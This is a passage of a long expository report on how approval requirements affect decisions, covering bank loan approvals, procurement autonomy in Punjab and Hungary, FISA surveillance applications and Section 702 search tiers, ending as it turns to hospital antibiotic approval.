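Physical distance cannot explain the harm, because the new manager worked in the same branch. This seems to conflict with the Argentine result, where a superior in the same branch used information much as the loan officer did. Individual borrowers may have less paperwork than large companies, so more depends on a junior manager's impression of them. An unfamiliar boss doesn't seem to be the reason, since routine changes of manager had no such effect. But an upgrade also brought larger loans into the branch, and some of the damage may have come from staff paying less attention to small loans.

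Removing a layer did not clearly repair the damage. Skrastins and Vig think this is because labour laws and relocation costs kept the surplus staff in place. Downgraded branches did seem to improve in districts where another branch was being upgraded at about the same time and could take those staff, although the evidence for this is weaker.

The upgrades had the opposite effect on larger loans. They had put an extra boss above the small loans, but they brought decisions on large ones closer to the borrower. Before an upgrade, the branch had to post applications for large loans to a regional or higher office, and an answer took about two months instead of ten days. Afterwards, the senior manager could decide many of them at the branch. The chance that a branch made such a loan in a given quarter rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth, and the terms varied more between borrowers.

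The gains on large loans did not make up for the losses on small ones, and late payments across all the branch's personal loans rose by 1.3 points. The bank as a whole may have benefited, because regional offices had fewer files to read and could do other work. Its profits grew during these years and it opened branches in 43 districts that had no bank before, but Skrastins and Vig had no similar bank to compare it with.

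The harm also disappeared in Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh, four states with a reputation for corruption. An extra layer raised late payments by 2 points in the rest of the country but had roughly no effect in these states. Skrastins and Vig found a similar pattern when they measured corruption by the share of survey respondents who had paid bribes for banking services, which ranged from about 1% in West Bengal to 39% in Bihar. Restricting a junior manager's discretion does less damage if the manager was using that discretion to collect bribes. The four states differ from the others in many ways besides corruption, but the result fits Aghion and Tirole's view that closer checking works best against known wrongs.

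### An approver who is paid to worry

In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) found a large benefit from approval at a major European bank. He analysed about 75,000 mortgage applications made between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank paid its loan officers partly by the volume they lent. Its risk managers received a fixed salary, and the bank held them responsible if too many loans went bad.

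A computer used only hard information to rate each applicant from 1 (best) to 12 (worst). At first, only loans larger than the value of the home needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009 the bank extended the requirement to some smaller loans with poor ratings. Among loans for 90% to 100% of the home's value, those rated 6 to 8 now needed approval, while those rated 1 to 5 remained exempt. The table shows how many of these loans defaulted within two years.

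| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4%, no approval needed | 4.4%, no approval needed |
| 6 | 14.2%, no approval needed | 2.5%, approval needed |
| 7 | 17.4%, no approval needed | 3.5%, approval needed |
| 8 | 16.0%, no approval needed | 4.8%, approval needed |

Defaults fell everywhere as the economy recovered, but they fell much further where approval was now required. Borrowers rated 6 defaulted less often than those rated 5, whom the bank considered better risks. Berg used a regression discontinuity, the method Raman and colleagues applied to drone strikes, but he looked for a jump at a rating rather than a date, so the loans on both sides of the threshold came from the same months and the same economy. He estimated that required approval cut the odds of default by about 66%. A difference-in-differences comparison across the whole bank gave almost 60%. The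 bank's staff told him that the threshold had no other use, such as setting prices.

These risk managers were about as far from the borrowers as the senior approvers in Argentina. They all worked in one city, never spoke to applicants, and communicated with loan officers by phone and email. But each was responsible for particular branches, so a loan officer always dealt with the same manager and usually got an answer within a day or two.

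The risk managers mostly read documents skeptically. One applicant's file included the rent from a flat twice, and the risk manager corrected the figure and refused the loan. A couple wanted to buy an old house but had not budgeted for repairs. Another couple, young and with fixed-term jobs and no savings, asked for €500,000. The risk manager requested their CVs, saw excellent degrees and several internships at well-known firms, and agreed. A reviewer could do all this without meeting the borrower, but needed a reason to look for problems.

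Berg argues that the difference in incentives explains the improvement. In slides for a talk in May 2014, he compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against making a candidate a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more about the candidate than anyone else, and the church rarely rejected candidates, but people who expected to face him were careful about whom they proposed. Similarly, a loan officer who knows a risk manager will read the file may correct it, ask for a smaller loan or drop a weak applicant.

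The bank's risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. For refusals alone to halve the default rate, the refused fifth would have had to default at three times the average rate. A skilled risk manager might be able to pick out such applications, so this calculation does not prove deterrence. Another hint of deterrence is that only 28% of applications that needed approval became loans, compared with 43% of the others. Refusing a fifth would lower that 43% only to about 34%. Loan officers abandoning applications may explain some of the remaining gap, but risky customers may also have found a lender elsewhere. Berg's slides list the direct evidence for deterrence as work in progress.

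Berg considered whether the risk managers' approval helped simply because they were more experienced. If so, it should have helped most when the loan officer was a novice, but it helped about equally whether the officer had handled many applications or few. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the estimate is imprecise, and Berg did not compare risk managers with different levels of experience.

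The approval rule also blocked good borrowers. Berg estimates that the loans it removed would have defaulted at about twice the average rate, or roughly 10% over two years near the threshold, so about nine in ten of these borrowers would have kept up their payments for that long. Refusing them could still make sense for the bank, which earned a margin of only about 1% a year on a good loan and expected to lose about 31% of the money on a bad one. On those figures, a loan isn't worthwhile if its two-year risk of default exceeds about 6%.

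### Independence, closeness and rank

The Indian and European results are consistent if an approver's incentives matter more than rank. India's new branch managers were senior, experienced and close at hand, but the bank judged them partly on how much they lent, as it did their juniors. Their second opinion therefore came from much the same point of view, and their presence may have discouraged the juniors from investigating. The European risk managers were distant and had no evident advantage in knowledge, but they gained nothing when a loan was approved.

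The kind of information also matters. A risk manager in another city can catch rent that was counted twice in a mortgage application, but a loan officer's judgement that a shopkeeper is reliable may be hard to convey to a senior officer who doesn't know the loan officer. So an independent approver can probably be distant when the important facts are in documents, but needs to be closer, or to know the requester well, when they are not. This is an inference from banks that differed in country, product and rules, and nobody has tested independence and closeness separately within a single bank.

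Requiring approval from an independent officer can also make the loan file less accurate. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. As in Berg's study, the loan officers wanted to lend, and the credit officers who approved their ratings did not share that interest. When a rating needed approval, loan officers proposed a higher one. About one in five of these ratings was one notch higher, on an eight-point scale, than it would have been without the requirement.

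The credit officers corrected only about one in eight of the inflated ratings. They were more likely to correct a rating when a loan officer had openly overridden the computer's rating, which required a written reason. They hardly ever reversed an increase that came from generous answers to questions about the firm's management or outlook, and experienced loan officers inflated those answers in particular. Brown and colleagues conclude that approval did not make the ratings more informative.

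Most of the Swiss study's evidence compares banks that required approval with banks that did not, and these banks may differ in other ways. At the one bank with a substantial mix of both, the effect was smaller and, with all the controls included, could have been due to chance. Still, the study shows how a devil's advocate might fail. Exaggerating in a file is risky if the approver can check its claims, but if the approver can't, it makes sense for the writer to exaggerate a little and expect the approver to discount the claims.

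### Getting past the cut-off

This can happen with hard information too. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank where a computer made the first decision. Loan officers typed in the applicant's details, and the system rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a fixed cut-off. The officers could not overrule it, but they could change the details and try again. A little-used risk database recorded every attempt, generally without the officers' knowledge.

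In one case from May 2009, an officer entered an application from a customer who wanted €4,000, earned €1,900 a month and owed €23,000. The system rejected it by one notch. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and lowered the debt to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debt to €19,000, and the system rejected the application again. The officer changed the debt back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

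The overall pattern points to manipulation, though some repeated attempts must have been honest corrections. In January 2009 the bank tightened its cut-off from a rating of 14 to 11 and left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Officers promptly shifted their extra attempts to applications near the new cut-off, and those that first scored 12 received 0.83 more attempts on average than before. Among loans that ended up exactly at the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. Defaults were also higher when the attempts followed one another quickly, and when the officer had lowered the customer's recorded debts or living costs, which is easier than inventing income that needs a payslip. The customer's first rating predicted default, but the later improvement in the rating added little information.

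An approval tier with a numerical boundary gives requesters an opportunity to avoid review, as the self-defence category did for air strikes, but they may not always take it. Skrastins and Vig found no bunching of loans just below the Indian branches' approval limits. In the mortgage study, Berg used what loan officers had first typed to correct for any later changes. The estimated effect of approval fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, although it also became less certain. Officers may have had less to lose on mortgages than on consumer loans, which may be one reason for the difference. A consumer loan customer on the wrong side of the cut-off was certain to be rejected, whereas risk managers approved four out of five mortgage applicants who were sent to them.

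## Government purchasing in Punjab: an experiment in moving authority to front-line officers

The banks changed their approval rules for their own reasons, so researchers had to work out afterwards what else had changed. In Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people, economists could instead decide by lottery which officials needed approval for what. Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government to change the rules for about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who buy supplies for public offices (*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, 2020).

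### How approval worked before

When a teacher asked for pens, for example, the procurement officer approved the request, usually collected three quotes and had to take the cheapest. After delivery, the officer sent the paperwork to the district branch of the Accountant General, an independent federal agency. Its staff, the monitors, checked that the purchase had followed the rules. If they were satisfied, they issued a cheque for the supplier. If not, they could ask for more documents, and the supplier had to wait for payment.

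The monitor approved the payment after the order had been placed, so a refusal came too late to stop a bad purchase, although the prospect of one may have discouraged some. The monitor's job was to check compliance with the rules, not whether the pens were good value. The officers' own priorities had also shifted towards compliance. They said much more often that incomplete paperwork would badly damage their careers than that overpaying would.

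### What the experiment changed

In June 2014 the researchers randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 of the offices took part. One group received more autonomy, another received performance pay, a third received both, and the fourth received neither.

Each officer in the autonomy group received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, roughly a tenth of the average office's budget, to spend without the monitor's prior approval. Auditors still examined this spending after the financial year ended, under the usual documentary rules. For all other purchases, the finance department issued a checklist of the documents that a monitor could lawfully demand, so monitors could no longer keep asking for new ones. Officers received the cash and the checklist together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

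Performance pay did not change the monitors' powers. A committee ranked officers by the value for money they achieved. The top 7.5% received two months' extra salary, the next 22.5% one month, the next 45% half a month and the rest nothing. The bonuses began in the first year and the autonomy in the second, so the main results come from the second year, when both were in effect.

### Comparing prices for the same pen

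Offices paid anything from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth about 25. To compare like with like, Bandiera and colleagues studied the 25 generic goods that offices bought most often, such as printer paper, soap and light bulbs. Officers entered the attributes of each item into an online system, and the researchers' staff visited offices at random to check the entries. They found no misreporting. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

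log(price) = α + η·(1 if the office had autonomy, otherwise 0) + attributes + quantity + type of good + district and department + error

where η is the effect of autonomy on the price of an otherwise identical item. They also used the untreated offices to put a price on each attribute, which gave an expected price for every item. If officers with autonomy had saved money by buying flimsier pens, the expected price of what they bought would have fallen. It did not.

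Autonomy alone cut prices by about 9%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 14% based on the standard error. Performance pay alone cut them by about 3%, but the plausible range runs from an 8% fall to a 3% rise. Combining the two did about as well as autonomy alone. The evidence that autonomy beats performance pay is weaker than it appears from these figures, because a difference that large would arise by chance 8% to 15% of the time, depending on how the researchers adjusted for the type of item.

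The effect of autonomy also varied widely between districts. Unspent budgets lapse at the end of June, so a monitor who holds up approvals until then has a great deal of power over an officer. Bandiera and colleagues gauged how obstructive each district's monitor was by the share of first-year purchases the monitor approved in June. Autonomy cut prices by about 13% where that share was above 22%, and had no clear effect elsewhere. Performance pay, by contrast, lowered prices only where the share was below about half, by 6% or 11% depending on the calculation.

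This split is more tentative than the average effect. The researchers thought of it only after the experiment had begun, and the lottery that assigned offices to rules did not assign monitors to districts. So slow districts may differ in other ways, although the June share was unrelated to districts' population, poverty, health or education. The researchers also drew the dividing lines where the estimated effects reached zero, which tends to make the two groups look more different than they are.

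Autonomy reduced the longest waits for approval. In districts with slow monitors, purchases made in July and August became less likely to wait until the following June. But suppliers' charges for late payment cannot explain the whole saving. Cash covered only a tenth of the average budget, so to account for all of it, suppliers would have had to add about 85% to the price for a six-month wait. Officers with autonomy also reported spending 16% more time on purchasing and less time negotiating with monitors. They cared less about whether a supplier could give credit or help get a payment approved, which left them freer to choose suppliers based on their goods.

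### An approver with interests of its own

Unlike Sah and Stiglitz's model of two approvers, Bandiera and colleagues' model includes bad motives. Officers and monitors can each be "aligned", meaning that they act in citizens' interests, or "misaligned", meaning that they are corrupt or lazy. A corrupt monitor may want a bribe before releasing a payment, and a lazy one may take months to release it. The supplier raises the price in both cases. The table shows the researchers' illustrative prices for an item that an honest supplier would sell for 100.

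| Officer | No monitor | Aligned monitor | Misaligned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Misaligned | 123 | 113 | 138 |

An aligned monitor saves 10 when the officer is misaligned. A misaligned monitor adds 35 to an honest officer's price and 15 to a dishonest officer's, since both now take a cut. If o is the share of officers who are misaligned and m the share of monitors, removing the monitor changes the average price by

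10·o·(1 − m) − 35·(1 − o)·m − 15·o·m

If half of each group is misaligned, removing prior approval lowers the average price from 121.5 to 111.5. With half the officers misaligned, requiring approval lowers the average price only if fewer than one monitor in six is misaligned. That threshold depends on invented prices, but more generally, if monitors in the model are no better aligned than officers, requiring their approval can only raise the average price. The researchers think monitors are often no better aligned, because the two groups tend to share a culture and face similar incentives and the same temptations.

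The table also shows why the effect of performance pay depended on the monitor. If a bonus makes a misaligned officer behave well, the price falls from 113 to 100 under an aligned monitor, but only from 138 to 135 under a misaligned monitor, who takes most of what the officer saves.

The cost-benefit test for database deletions assumed a fixed cost for review and delay, either $50 or $500. In Punjab, the approver could choose that cost and might even profit from raising it. The monitors worked for a separate agency from the requester, but that independence did not prevent this. Berg's risk managers were also independent, but their bank held them responsible when too many loans went bad, whereas the monitors' job was to check the paperwork.

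Bandiera and colleagues suggest doing more of the checking after the purchase. An officer has less reason to bribe a monitor who cannot block a payment, and the government could reward monitors with a share of any savings. Autonomy did not make extreme overpayment more common, and if anything the highest prices fell too. This weakens the case for strict prior approval as a way to prevent rare scandals, at least for items like pens and light bulbs, where even a scandalous price does limited damage. It is weak evidence about larger purchases such as a hospital or a bridge.

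### Where discretion raised prices

In 2011 Hungary let public buyers skip the open auction for contracts with an expected value below 25 million forint (about $90,000) and instead invite at least three firms of their choice. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024) found that this discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors and benefited firms with connections to the governing party.

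Buyers set the expected value themselves, and after the reform many contracts landed just under the limit. A simple comparison of contracts on either side would therefore mix the effect of discretion with differences between buyers who sought it and those who didn't. An earlier draft, *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2017), used contracts from before the reform to estimate how many buyers had moved below the limit and to correct for it. Without the correction, winning bids just below the limit were 9% higher relative to the expected value, and the winning firms were 32% less productive. With it, discretion raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered contractors' productivity by 10% to 12%. The correction relies on a model of how buyers choose, but two versions of that model gave similar results.

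Buyers were also willing to give up more of a contract's value to avoid an auction when a politically connected firm was bidding. As a result, a limit of about 6 million forint did better than no limit in the draft's simulations, even though discretion made the affected contracts worse. The buyers with the worst contracts shrank them to fit under the limit, so less public money went into them.

Punjab's officers and Hungary's buyers gained different powers. The Punjab experiment removed part of an official's veto over payment and left the rules on quotes in place. The Hungarian reform removed an open competition, which had limited favouritism without needing an approver's consent, and gave buyers control over who could compete. The purchases also differed. Anyone can look up the price of a light bulb, but a fair price for a $90,000 service is harder to judge, which gives an official more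 room to favour a friend. Officials' honesty may matter too, as it seemed to in the Indian bank's branches. All these explanations are plausible, but we cannot tell from the two studies how much each one matters.

A more senior body may help if it is outside the local relationships. In *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, Baránek and Titl (2024) found that firms in the Czech Republic connected to the politicians in power charged more, by about 6% of the estimated cost, with no gain in quality. Oversight from a higher level of government reduced the overpricing. According to a draft by Baránek and Titl (2020), the overseers were agencies set up by national ministries, which supervised local and regional projects with European Union funding. Those projects may differ from others in ways besides oversight, and Baránek and Titl call the evidence suggestive in the draft.

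*Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects* (Calvo, Cui and Serpa, 2019) compared 262,857 American federal projects on either side of a budget cut-off above which procurement officers actively oversee the contractor. Oversight increased delays by 6.1% to 13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4% to 1.6%. It was most obstructive when the contractor was inexperienced, where one might have expected it to be most useful.

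### Warrants for American contracting officers

A US government contracting officer gets the authority to sign contracts from a personal certificate of appointment, usually called a warrant. *1.603-3 Appointment* (2026), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), requires the certificate to state any limits on the officer's authority beyond those already in law. The health department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations give $1 million and "unlimited" as examples of a warrant's maximum. An older version of the FAR required agencies to make these limits readily available to the public, so a supplier could check whether an officer had the power to sign.

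Agencies can attach evidence of skill to the credential. The Federal Highway Administration refers to a certification based on education, training and experience. Under the Air Force's *MP5301.603-90 Selection, Appointment, and Termination of Appointment of Contracting Officers*, staff must enter every warrant in a central tracking tool, along with a certificate from a contracting officer test. For very small purchases, the FAR encourages agencies to give authority to the people who will use the goods.

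Competence seems to improve purchasing. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, measured it by how US federal employees rated the quality of their own unit's work. Skilled offices take on harder contracts, so a simple comparison would mislead. NASA, for example, ranked among the most competent agencies but had worse delays and overruns than the Department of Veterans Affairs, which ranked among the least. Decarolis and colleagues therefore used changes in competence that followed the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in competence cut delays by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and renegotiations by about half. The method assumes that such a death affects contracts only through the office's competence, which is debatable if the person who died was managing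 one of those contracts.

These figures describe whole offices, so we cannot tell from them whether officers with a warrant, or a higher limit on one, make better decisions. In Punjab, an officer's length of service, pay grade and education did not predict how well autonomy worked. Decarolis and colleagues found signs that cooperation within an office mattered more than individual skills, and suggested that governments certify purchasing offices as well as the people in them.

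## Surveillance requests in the United States: senior signatures on inaccurate files

The FBI needs a series of signatures, the last from a judge, to wiretap someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent. The judge sits on a secret court that Congress created in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. The target doesn't know about the application and has no lawyer in court to challenge it, so the government has to find its own mistakes.

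### Who signs a FISA application

The table shows how the approval chain worked in 2016 and 2017. It draws on *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

| Person | What they mainly see | What they attest |
|---|---|---|
| FBI agent on the case | The investigation's own records | Every factual statement has a supporting document |
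| The agent's supervisor | The draft and the supporting documents | The documents support every statement |
| Justice Department lawyer | What the agent sends, and answers to questions | Drafts the application, but does not swear to the facts |
| Agent at FBI headquarters | The draft and the field office's verification | Under oath, that the facts are true |
| Senior FBI certifier, usually the director or deputy director | The finished application and a summary | The aim is foreign intelligence that ordinary methods could not reasonably obtain |
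| Attorney General, or a deputy | The finished application, often with a briefing | The application meets the law's requirements |
| Judge | The application, with advice from the court's lawyers | There is probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and uses the phone or account in question |

Only the agent and the supervisor had to go through the supporting documents. They followed the Woods Procedures, named after the FBI lawyer who drafted them in 2001. For each factual statement, the agent puts a supporting document in a "Woods File". WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications* explains that a statement that the target travelled on a certain date should be backed by a document such as a plane ticket.

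The Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) describes the procedures as a safeguard in the absence of the usual adversarial process. But they require documents only for the statements in the application, whereas a defence lawyer would also look for facts that the agent left out.

The director signs off on the purpose of the surveillance, and the Attorney General signs off on its legality. The judge does rule on the facts, but has to rely on the application for them.

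### The Carter Page applications

Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI obtained four orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Five senior officials signed one or more of the applications, and a different judge approved each. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. It found no evidence that agents had made them on purpose, but it was not satisfied with their explanations.

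Some of the worst problems were omissions. Another US agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The first application cited his dealings with one of those officers as evidence against him but left out his relationship with the agency. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted parts of the reports. The last two renewals stated that this source had seemed truthful and cooperative but did not mention the contradictions.

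Before the final renewal, the headquarters agent who would swear to the application asked whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" and passed it on to the agent, who then swore to a misleading application.

Senior review did improve the first application in one respect. A senior Justice Department lawyer asked whether Steele was working for a political campaign, and after several rounds of questions the application gained a footnote about his possible bias. Anyone reading the draft could see that Steele's motives mattered, but not that Page had been helping another agency.

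The court disclosed in January 2020 that the Justice Department had conceded at least the last two applications lacked probable cause. Rod Rosenstein, who signed the last one as deputy attorney general, told senators later that year that he would not have signed it if he had known about the problems.

### Errors in all 29 applications

Page's case was politically unusual, so the department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, looked at more ordinary ones. His staff chose 29 applications concerning Americans that eight FBI field offices had submitted over five years. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of its Woods Procedures* (2020) reported that the FBI could not find the Woods File for four of them, and did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 all had problems, about 20 each on average and about 65 in the worst case. Some statements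 had no supporting document, and others had one that contradicted them or did not clearly support them.

The audit shows that errors regularly remained in applications after everyone in the approval chain had signed. The auditors did not choose the 29 applications at random, so the error rate may be different for the rest. The court had also approved all 29, so the audit cannot show how many errors the chain had caught in other applications.

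Most of the errors were minor. The FBI and Justice Department lawyers later told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, four of which they judged material, meaning that they could have influenced the court's decision. The department's Office of the Inspector General published its full audit in September 2021. Its count was higher, at more than 400 failures to follow the procedures, because it included statements whose support was missing from the file but turned up elsewhere. It also reported missing or incomplete files for about 180 of more than 7,000 applications, and criticised officials for playing down the problem.

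At most four of the 29 applications had a material error, which seems much better than the Page case. But the auditors checked the statements in each application against its file, which would not reveal most omissions.

### Why more readers did not help

If each of the six people who review an application after the agent had an independent 50% chance of catching a serious error, fewer than 2% of errors would get through. But if an error were visible only in the supporting documents, and only the supervisor opened them, half of these errors would still get through, however many other people read the application. A senior official who sees only the agent's version of the facts has little basis for the independent judgement that Sah and Stiglitz's model requires.

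Agents might still have prepared their files more carefully if they had expected somebody to check them, as loan officers may have done before sending mortgages to Berg's risk managers. FBI and Justice Department lawyers did check some Woods Files every year, but they told the field office in advance which ones. The national security blog emptywheel (2020) objected that such reviews test the accuracy of the paperwork rather than the procedure, and proposed collecting files without notice. Even with notice, the reviewers found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. According to Horowitz's memorandum, the FBI had not used these results to assess whether the procedures were working.

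In 2024 Congress addressed omissions by requiring applications to include any information known to the applicant that might clear the target, unless it only repeats other evidence. Each application must also include a certification that it is accurate and complete. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, describes these changes. Requests to extend surveillance of an American must also generally go back to the same judge, who can compare them with the earlier application.

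### Two readings of a low refusal rate

The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. It granted 267 as proposed, modified 69, refused part of 15 and refused none outright. One was still pending at the end of the year. The court changed or partly refused about 24% of the applications it decided. A modification might shorten the surveillance, change the description of the target or require the government to report back.

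Critics say a court that refuses nothing outright looks like a rubber stamp. Defenders reply that the government revises or withdraws weak requests before a judge can refuse them. The counting rules support part of this reply. The government usually submits a draft first, and if it drops the draft after learning that the court would not approve it, the statistics count this as a refusal. None were counted in 2024, so withdrawals of that kind cannot explain the lack of refusals that year. But if the government adds facts in response to the court's doubts and then wins approval, the application can count as granted without modification. The figures also leave out requests that Justice Department lawyers stopped before they reached the court.

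The court can refuse requests. ODNI reports that in January 2025 it turned down an application because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power was using each of the places or accounts in question. In February it rejected a plan for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking because two agencies' privacy rules were not strict enough, and it approved an amended version in April.

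A judge could find these defects in the documents submitted. But even a careful judge would have approved the Page applications, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how well the chain catches false or missing facts. Unannounced checks of a random sample of approved applications against the FBI's full records would be a better one.

### Approval tiers for searches about Americans

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The government had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The data includes their communications with Americans. The FBI receives data on about 3% of the targets and can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. It must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

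For years many FBI staff misunderstood or ignored that standard. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists improper searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI responded with approval tiers, which Congress extended in April 2024.

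| Search | Required approver |
|---|---|
| Any term that identifies an American | A supervisor or lawyer by law; only lawyers under FBI policy |
| A "batch job" that runs many searches at once | An FBI lawyer |
| A US religious organisation | An FBI lawyer |
| Certain especially sensitive subjects, such as public officials and political candidates | The FBI's deputy director |

The law bars political appointees from taking part in approving certain sensitive searches, which gives the most senior approvers some independence as well as rank.

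The person who runs a search also labels it, so, as with air strikes, an early mistake can keep the search out of the stricter tiers. In 2021 Justice Department lawyers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches. In over 90% of these, the searcher had labelled an American as a non-American.

### What reduced the searches

The number of searches for Americans fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2025. The counts below come from The Record and ODNI, and each year runs from December to November.

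| Year | Searches | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve large batches; written reasons in the user's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director approves sensitive searches; annual online training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; data removed from a tool that searched many databases |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval for every search about an American |
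| 2025 | 7,413 | None on this scale |

Counting rules affect the totals. The FBI counts each different search term once, so one person with a passport number and several email addresses can add many searches. If a batch contains 49 foreigners and one American, all 50 count as searches for Americans. The FBI also began removing duplicates when it reported its 2022 figures, but this explains little of the fall, because the count under the old method still dropped from about 3.4 million in 2021 to about 204,000 in 2022. A more important distortion came from roughly 1.9 million searches in 2021 that concerned potential victims of foreign cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Without them, the fall under the old method is still about 86%.

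The new default must have caused much of the change. Until mid-2021, FBI systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, because the designers did not want agents to miss a threat. Many people therefore searched it without knowing, and would not have thought to ask for approval even if a rule had required it. The FBI reversed the default in one system in June 2021 and in another that August.

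In the same June, the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, a rule that now covers all batches. This is probably the scheme's best use of an approver, because a batch can do a lot of harm (a single request can affect 19,000 donors) and takes little work per search to review. But the first change of default came in the same month, so the yearly totals can't show how much each contributed. The deputy director's approval, which began in March 2022, covers too few searches to explain much of the overall fall, although it may have prevented some especially damaging ones.

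Requiring approval for every search cannot explain most of the next big fall, in 2024, because the law took effect on April 20, almost five months into the reporting year. At the average pace of 2023, the FBI would already have made about 22,000 searches by then, four times its actual total for the whole reporting year. Agents must have cut back before the requirement began. The new penalties and the removal of the data from the multi-database tool in September 2023 are likely reasons.

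### Compliance, and searches nobody made

The share of searches that followed the rules also rose before universal approval began. An FBI statement published by HSToday in 2023 reported 96% compliance after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, up 14 percentage points. In March 2026, ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* put the rate at 98.9%. If the figures are comparable, violations fell from 18% of searches to 4%, then to about 1% in the period that included universal approval.

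The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded in a 2025 review that widespread improper searching of Americans appeared to have stopped, and that most remaining violations were slips such as typing errors. It credited several reforms made before and after the 2024 law. The review covered only one year, which the inspector general considered too short to show a lasting change. It also relied on Justice Department lawyers to decide which searches broke the rules. The inspector general found that a filtering tool in the main database had run searches that the FBI did not track, so the official counts may be somewhat low.

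The law allows either lawyers or supervisors to approve searches, but the FBI limited approval to lawyers, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted that compliance improved afterward. The FBI had considered letting supervisors approve some searches but decided against it for the time being. Lawyers may well be better at this, since staff often did not understand the legal standard, and a lawyer can use the written reasons to check whether a request meets it. That advantage would come from expertise rather than rank. But no one has compared lawyers with supervisors on similar requests, and too much else changed at the same time to attribute the improvement to the choice of approver.

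The reforms may also have discouraged useful searches. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that they were very worried about staff not running searches they should and missing threats as a result. The wrongful refusal rate would not show this effect, because it covers only requests that someone made. The inspector general did not investigate why searches had declined.

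Section 702 expired in June 2026 after the House failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Existing court orders let the agencies continue collecting until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms. These advocates have long sought a warrant requirement, under which a judge would have to approve searches about Americans. If each of the 7,413 search terms used in 2025 had needed its own warrant, the court would have received about 21 times the 352 applications it received in 2024.

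## Hospitals: specialist approval of antibiotics and closer supervision by senior doctors

The senior officials who signed FISA applications rarely saw the documents behind them. A hospital specialist who has to approve a drug can often open the patient's record easily, but may rely on a phone call instead. Researchers have measured what goes wrong in those calls and have run randomised trials of closer supervision by senior doctors.

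### Privileges, protected drugs and trainees

Besides a medical licence, a doctor needs privileges from the hospital. These are a list of the procedures and treatments the doctor may carry out there, and the hospital grants them after checking his or her training and record. A general surgeon may have privileges to remove an appendix but not to operate on a heart. Privileges cover a whole class of actions, so the surgeon doesn't need a colleague's consent for each appendix removal.

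Rules on powerful drugs often combine credentials with case-by-case approval. Children's Minnesota's *Implementation of Protected Antimicrobials* (2022) lets certain specialists, such as those in infectious disease, order protected drugs like the antibiotic meropenem. Other doctors must name an authorised prescriber or pick a pre-approved use. One such use allows meropenem for 48 hours if the patient's record shows a history of a particular kind of resistant bacterium.

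Trainees work under looser control. In the United States, a resident is a qualified doctor in specialty training, and an attending physician is the senior doctor responsible for the patient. *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision* explains that residents start under direct supervision and earn more autonomy over time. They also tend to want less supervision than their attendings want to give.

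### Who answers the phone

Doctors have good reason to prescribe a strong antibiotic when a patient is very ill. But overuse promotes resistant bacteria, and much of the harm falls on other patients later. Many hospitals therefore have an antimicrobial stewardship programme, in which a team tries to limit unnecessary use.

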